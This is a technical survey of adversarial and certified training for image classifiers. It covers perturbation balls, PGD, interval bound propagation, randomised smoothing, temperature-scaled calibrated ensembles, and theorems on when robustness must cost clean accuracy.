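# Calibrated ensembles and the robustness-accuracy trade-off in adversarial and certified training

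## Background: two ways to train for robustness, and what calibration means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's ability to keep a correct answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the picture to make it fail. Researchers train for it in two main ways. In adversarial training, they attack the model throughout training and train it on the attacked pictures. In certified training, they train the model so that a program can later prove, for individual pictures, that no small change alters the answer. Both methods usually reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, a group of models with combined outputs, in which some members are accurate and others robust. Whether that helps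 depends partly on calibration, which concerns whether a confidence of 80% means the same thing for each model.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

The stock illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a panda. A network labels the photograph correctly, then gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to a human. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such copies adversarial examples. They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the shortest change $r$ that made the classifier $f$ answer $l$ while $x+r$ remained a legal image:

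$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled a second network, depending on the pair of networks. This matters for ensembles because one model may share another's weakness.

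*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average absolute value $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each moves the sum by about $96m$.

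To measure robustness, researchers first fix how large a change the attacker may make. The perturbation ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all permitted images:

$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

The ball's shape depends on the norm, the measure of size written with double bars. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes the ball a box. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which makes the ball round. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An l2 radius of 1 allows one value to change by all 255 steps, or a thousand values to change by 8 steps each.

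An l-infinity radius has no equivalent l2 radius. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the corners of the l-infinity box of radius 8/255 are an l2 distance of about 1.74 from the centre. An l2 ball large enough to reach those corners also allows one pixel to change from black to white, which is outside the box.

Five public image collections carry most of the evidence:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes.
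- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: the same format with 100 classes.
- TinyImageNet: a reduced version of ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes.
- ImageNet: about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The usual l-infinity radii differ widely between datasets. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Larger radii are workable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either black or white.

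### Three accuracies and the order between them

Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the right label everywhere in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the input. Researchers want this number but normally cannot compute it for a network of realistic size. Deciding exactly whether a network is robust at one input is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

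Researchers therefore bracket it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks anyone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has proved that the answer holds throughout the ball. For the same model, test set and radius,

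$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

The order follows from which inputs count towards each figure. Every certified input is truly robust because it has a valid proof. A truly robust input has no adversarial example in its ball, so every attack on it fails and it also counts as empirically robust. An attacker may leave the image unchanged, so an input that the model misclassifies before any attack never counts as empirically robust.

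An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, and a verifier can fail to prove that a model is robust even when it is. Incomplete verifiers use approximate bounds, so they are fast but sometimes cannot decide. Complete verifiers would settle every case given unlimited time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) ran a complete verifier for up to ten minutes per image, used a less computationally demanding method if that failed, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the model is fragile, or only that it is hard to analyse.

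### Adversarial training: the worst case from below

Both kinds of training start from one objective, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $D$ is the distribution of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and $L$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the image in the ball with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing $\theta$. When the radius is zero, the maximum disappears and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

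Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by actually attacking. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, then updated the network on the attacked image. The image PGD finds is one point in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the true maximum, and adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

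The quality of the bound depends on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and training against it cut one MNIST network's error on adversarial examples from that method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large radii, networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD.

PGD has a milder form of the same problem. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at radius 0.3, had a measured accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point. Strengthening the attack on the same network lowered this to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that attacks using only gradients would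 not do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but such attacks could still miss isolated misclassified points. Gowal and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points on a handwritten eight, and the network still classified it as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

To make results comparable, many papers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack is a harder test than a few steps of PGD, but it still gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

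### Certified training: the worst case from above

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with a provable upper bound. This bound is usually computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the whole ball through the network as a box, layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wz+b$ and the incoming box has centre $\mu$ and a vector $r$ of half-widths, one per coordinate, then the outgoing box has centre $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. ReLU layers replace negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU never decreases, IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

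Mao and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy network, $y = 2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, with both inputs anywhere in $[-1,1]$.

1. Each input has centre 0 and half-width 1, and both weights are 1. The sum has centre 0 and half-width 2, so it lies in $[-2,2]$.
2. ReLU turns the lower end into 0 and leaves the upper end alone, which gives $[0,2]$.
3. Subtracting from 2 reverses the ends: $2-2=0$ and $2-0=2$. So $y$ lies in $[0,2]$.

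The three lines of arithmetic above show that $y\ge 0$ for infinitely many inputs. If $y$ were the correct label's score minus the score of the only other label, a lower bound above zero would prove robustness. Here the lower bound is exactly zero, so the proof fails, as it should, because the two labels tie at $x_1=x_2=1$.

The box in this example is exact, which is unusual. If the network is instead $y=3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, IBP puts each ReLU term in $[0,2]$ and hence $y$ in $[-1,3]$, which does not determine its sign. In fact, $y$ never falls below 1. The first term reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$ and the second only when $x_2=-1$, so they cannot both equal 2 at the same input, but interval arithmetic bounds $y$ as if they could. In a deep network, the bounds become looser as these errors accumulate over the layers.

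To train with IBP, one takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and computes the loss on that pessimistic combination. No point in the ball can do worse. Melis and colleagues write the resulting chain for a single image as

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained this way adapts until the crude boxes fit it fairly closely, with about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds generally produces worse networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that methods built on the loose boxes currently give the best results. A common explanation is that tighter bounds produce a loss that jumps as the parameters change, which makes it hard to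 minimize by gradient descent.

Pure IBP training lowers clean accuracy considerably, and most recent methods reduce this drop by combining the PGD loss, a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with the IBP loss, an upper bound. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises $(1-\tau)L_{\text{PGD}}+\tau L_{\text{IBP}}$, where $\tau$ sets the weight on the upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites earlier work which found it crucial that a loss can be tuned continuously between the two bounds. Such a mixture may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee has to come from running a verifier on the trained network.

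### Randomised smoothing

A different route to a proof avoids analysing the inside of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, and count which label $f$ returns most often. That majority label is the answer of a new, smoothed classifier. If the top label's share of the votes is at least $p$, with $p>1/2$, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the l2 radius

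$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$R$ is the certified radius around this one image, and the noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share $p$ of the distribution. It is 0 at $p=0.5$, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99. With $\sigma=0.5$, a vote share of 90% therefore certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16.

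The proof uses the worst-case $f$ consistent with $p$. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves all its noisy copies by $\delta$. The top label's share falls the most when $f$ divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and it then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. That stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since such an $f$ could exist, no larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone.

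In practice, one estimates the vote share by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. Sampling also limits the radius one can certify. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the safe estimate of $p$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of roughly $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a larger radius requires more samples or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy.

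### Calibration and temperature

A model is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, matches how often it is right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

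$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while another 40 average 0.70 and 65% of them are right. The calibration error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$, or 8%.

Guo and colleagues found modern networks typically overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence, and training pushes it to do so. The remedy that worked best in their tests of image classifiers was also about the simplest, temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive constant $T$ first:

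$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

If a classifier gives cat a score of 2 and dog a score of 0, the probability of cat is 0.88 at $T=1$, 0.73 at $T=2$, and 0.98 at $T=0.5$. The prediction is cat each time, because dividing both scores by a positive number leaves the larger score larger, and softmax preserves the order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property in general. One normally chooses $T$ to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. Doing so cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

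### Averaging several models

The most common way to combine classifiers is to average their probabilities for each label and predict the label with the highest average. Changing a model's temperature does not change the label that model predicts, but it can change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose model A scores cat 4 points above dog, and model B scores dog 2 points above cat. Their probabilities for cat are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55, so the ensemble predicts cat. Now suppose held-out data show that A is badly overconfident and needs a temperature of 4, while B needs no correction. The new temperature lowers A's probability for cat to 0.73 and the average to 0.43, so the ensemble predicts dog.

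With two models and two labels, scaling before averaging can change the ensemble's answer only if the models have separate temperatures. If they share one, the model with the larger confidence gap between its first and second choices determines the answer at any temperature. With three models, even a shared temperature can change the answer. Suppose one model favours cat by a gap of 6 and two favour dog by a gap of 2 each. The average probability of cat is 0.41 at $T=1$ and 0.52 at $T=4$. Low temperatures turn the average into something close to a majority vote, while high ones let a single large gap outweigh two small ones. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, state more generally that scaling before averaging can alter the ensemble's answer. Scaling after averaging, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls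 pool-then-calibrate, always leaves the answer unchanged.

Calibrating the members of an ensemble does not make the ensemble calibrated. In the experiments of *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021), when each member used its best temperature, the ensembles were less confident than their accuracy warranted, because averaging members that disagree gives less extreme probabilities. When combining a standard model with a robust one, though, temperature is mainly useful for stopping either model from dominating merely because its scores are large. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) base their calibrated ensembles on this idea in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*. They fit one temperature per model on held-out data and then average the probabilities.

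That recipe fits the temperature on ordinary held-out images, and the result may be quite wrong for attacked ones. An undefended MNIST network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

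## Theory: when robustness must cost accuracy, and when it need not

Theorists have given seemingly contradictory explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. Some prove that, for certain data distributions, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Others show that such a classifier exists for data like the common image datasets, in which case the loss would come from limited training data or the training methods. Certification reduces accuracy further because the classifier's robustness must also be provable by the chosen method.

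### Data that force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed the best-known example of a forced choice. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

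The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label in, say, 95% of cases. Each weak feature is random noise whose mean is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. One weak feature alone is nearly useless, but the average of all $d$ has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}$, that average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses only the weak features is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

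An attacker who may change each feature by $2\eta$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. With 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, the attacker needs to change each one by only about 0.11, whereas reversing the sign of the strong feature takes a change of more than 1.

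No other classifier escapes the problem. Let $\alpha$ be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs with a correct strong feature, and $\beta$ its error rate on clean inputs with a misleading one. Its clean error is $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. Now suppose the attacker alters an input with a correct strong feature. The weak features now point to the opposite label and the strong feature contradicts them, so the input is statistically identical to a clean input of the opposite label with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked input right exactly when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens with probability $\beta$. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability $\alpha$ on attacked inputs with a misleading strong feature. If the clean error is at most $\delta$, then

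$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;p\beta+(1-p)\alpha\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

where the last step uses $p\ge 1/2$.

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The strong feature indicates the wrong class on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 1% clean error must overrule it on at least four fifths of them. It then overrules the strong feature at the same rate on attacked inputs, where that feature is usually right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data cannot raise these limits, because the proof covers every possible classifier.

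One objection is that the attack can change the most probable label. If an input has label $+1$ and a misleading strong feature of $-1$, all the evidence points to $-1$ after the attack, and anyone who knew the distribution would also answer $-1$. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this is not a proper adversarial example, though it grants that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection also applies when the strong feature is correct, because the weak features together outweigh it. The attack therefore changes the most probable label of almost every input. With photographs, by contrast, researchers choose radii at which a person still sees the same object.

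### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can obtain a wrong answer, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error for any classifier and any data, because an attacker succeeds either on an input the classifier already gets wrong or on one it gets right within $\epsilon$ of the boundary.

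This identity does not force a trade-off, since both terms can be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they cannot both be zero. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no clean error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its prediction.

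Their training method, TRADES, puts an adjustable weight on the second part:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output within the ball, whether or not the output is correct, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. In the strip example, the solution tends towards the accurate classifier as $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero and towards the constant one as $1/\lambda$ grows. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, about 8/255:

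| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy as robustness increases. Going from 0.1 to 1 gains 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 1 to 5 gains 6 points and loses 5. On MNIST at radius 0.1, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range, so how severe the trade-off is depends heavily on the data.

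### Classes in image datasets lie far apart

If images of different classes were as close together as the strips, robustness would necessarily reduce accuracy. To check whether they are, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with coarser classes. The paper excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from these two datasets.

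| Dataset | Radius used in attacks | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The balls around two images cannot overlap if the radius is below half the distance between them. On CIFAR-10 this limit is about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

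Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest member. An input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a move shorter than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The theorem does not cover the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues, because the weak features there follow normal distributions, which extend without limit in both directions, so the two classes overlap.

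However, the measurements cover only finite samples, while the theorem depends on the distance between the classes over all possible images. Even if that distance is large, constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing where every possible cat picture lies. The training images don't provide this, because a new cat picture may be far from all of them, and the nearest one may be of a dog.

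*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when learning algorithms generally fail to find it. In its family of distributions, the sign of one fragile feature always gives the label, so a learner can reach 100% clean accuracy using that feature alone. The robust features also determine the label, but through a function that differs between distributions. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every distribution, yet any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average, barely better than guessing between two labels.

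Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and 93.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and fairly robust on 50,000 images at once, but it generalized poorly. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES model's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also raised the model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the 96.7% of a standard model with dropout.

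### How correct extra data can hurt

Training on additional images can lower clean accuracy even when their labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in linear regression without noise, where the true rule $y=x^\top\theta^*$ is perfectly accurate and robust. The learner has more parameters than data points and picks the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly.

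In a three-dimensional example, suppose the true parameters are $\theta^*=(1,0,\theta_3)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with its correct target. The minimum-norm solution recovers $\theta_3$ and sets the other two parameters to zero, so its only error is 1, in the first parameter. If we add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1, the first two parameters must sum to 1, and the minimum-norm solution sets each to 0.5. This halves the error in the first parameter but creates an error of 0.5 in the second, which was previously correct.

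The effect on accuracy depends on how much each feature varies in the population. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, adding the point changes the expected squared error from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. The error therefore increases whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. With variances of 1 and 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75. In adversarial training the extra points are altered copies of training images, which can likewise make the learner fit fine local detail better and the broad pattern worse. The harm disappears once the data cover every direction, because then only the true parameters fit the data.

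This account implies that more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrows as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as they added more. Both patterns fit an analysis by Min and colleagues, in which the gap for weak attackers first widens with more data and then closes. The gap remains even with unlimited data if attackers are strong enough to change the true label.

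Unlabelled images can reduce the trade-off. In robust self-training, one trains a standard model, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a robust model on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that with unlimited unlabelled data this removes the trade-off entirely in their regression setting. On CIFAR-10, self-training with 500,000 extra images raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% on clean images and from 45.8% to 58.5% under attack. This closed more than half the gap in clean accuracy to the standard model, which had 95.2%. But a standard model given the same extra images, which is a fairer baseline, reached 96.4%, 4.6 points above the robust model.

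### Which assumptions separate the results

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that classify a new case using labelled examples in their input, where the classes are overlapping normal distributions. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training at any radius above zero leaves a fixed amount of extra clean error, unless the underlying signal has only one dimension. With two or more dimensions, the best robust classifier weights the features differently from the best clean one.

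*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far a robust classifier can be from the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible clean error, when the two-class classifiers considered are very flexible. It uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other set. This distance is at most of order $\epsilon$ when the Bayes classifier is regular enough, and at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ otherwise. The bound limits how far the boundary moves, but the number of images that end up on the wrong side depends on how many lie near it.

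| Result | Can one classifier be best at both? | Training data | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | No | Unlimited | The attack makes one class look like the other |
| Zhang and colleagues, strip example | No | Unlimited | Every input lies near a boundary |
| *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers* | No, with two or more dimensions | Unlimited | Robustness needs different feature weights |
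| Morris and colleagues | Nearly, at small radii | Limited or unlimited | The boundary moves a bounded distance |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Full knowledge of each class | No cost |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes | Limited | The learner prefers the wrong simple solution |
| *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* | Yes | Limited | The robust rule is too hard to learn |

These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues shows that in some cases no amount of data removes the trade-off, and the regression example shows that a measured loss of accuracy can arise without a conflict in the data. An invented distribution is enough to refute a general claim, but neither result gives the size of the loss for a trained network. The factor of 19, for instance, comes from choosing $p=0.95$, and photographs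 do not divide neatly into one strong feature and many weak ones.

The dispute is therefore about which invented distribution photographs resemble. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people recognise objects accurately and do not notice small pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues counter that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks exploit fragile features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of accuracy may depend on those features. The distances between classes and the gap between training and test results better support limited generalisation as the explanation for most of the accuracy loss at the usual radii. This explanation has not led to a solution, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares published robust models with standard ones, still finds a substantial accuracy gap.

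### What interval bounds cannot certify

A certified model must be robust in a way that its verifier can prove. For IBP, this is a real restriction even in one dimension. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points, at $-2$, $0$ and $2$, with labels negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. A small network achieves this:

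$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=1-|x| .$$

IBP can prove robustness around zero only for radii below 0.5, half the true range. Within $\epsilon$ of zero, each ReLU term lies between 0 and $\epsilon$, so IBP gives a lower bound of $1-2\epsilon$. The true minimum is $1-\epsilon$, because the two terms are never positive together.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would be positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative just outside, so by continuity it would equal zero at both $-1$ and $1$. They show that when a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, IBP's bounds already include that output for some strictly smaller interval between them. IBP's bounds therefore include zero for some interval strictly between $-1$ and $1$, even though the network is positive there.

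A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. When points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, IBP at radius $\alpha$ cannot certify any such network on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, which is nine or more at radius 0.5.

Mirman and colleagues offer these theorems as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was then about 60% and standard accuracy was over 95%. The three-point theorem seems too narrow to explain this gap. It rules out certification at radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between classes, whereas the radii 2/255 and 8/255 are about 7% and 30% of that limit on CIFAR-10. Earlier work that they cite also proved that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function, but training may not find these networks.

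Tighter verifiers have limits as well. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that replace each ReLU with a convex region containing all its possible inputs and outputs. More precise methods can exactly analyse networks for more functions of a single input. But with several inputs, even the most precise method that treats each ReLU separately fails within a simple class of functions that includes the maximum of two numbers. Expressiveness can't fully explain the accuracy gap, though, since the loose interval boxes usually still work better for training.

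### How smoothing shrinks decision regions

Randomised smoothing avoids interval bounds but changes the classifier itself. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that a bounded decision region shrinks when the noise is large enough. Most noisy copies of an image just inside a rounded edge fall outside the region, so the vote goes against the class and the edge moves inward, whereas a flat boundary does not move in this way.

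High dimension makes the effect severe. Gaussian noise on $d$ pixel values has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$, that is about 28, as far as from a uniformly mid-grey image to a corner of the space of legal images. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a region inside a ball of radius $R$ vanishes once

$$\sigma>R\sqrt{c/d},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes. For certification, which compares one class with all the rest, $c$ is 2. The smallest ball around all legal images has radius $\sqrt{d}/2$, which gives a limit of about 0.707 in any dimension. If a class's region fits inside that ball, no image in it can receive a certificate at a higher noise level.

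Trained networks do obtain certificates at $\sigma=1$ and above, so their regions must extend beyond the legal images. Training on noisy images encourages this, because many of those images have pixel values below 0 or above 1. The remaining damage is uneven. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, with the same noise level in training and in voting, the weakest class suffered most:

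| Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy, weakest class | Accuracy, strongest class | Mean certified radius, correct images | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column counts misclassified images as having radius zero. Its values peak and then fall, because beyond a certain noise level the larger certificates no longer make up for the additional errors.

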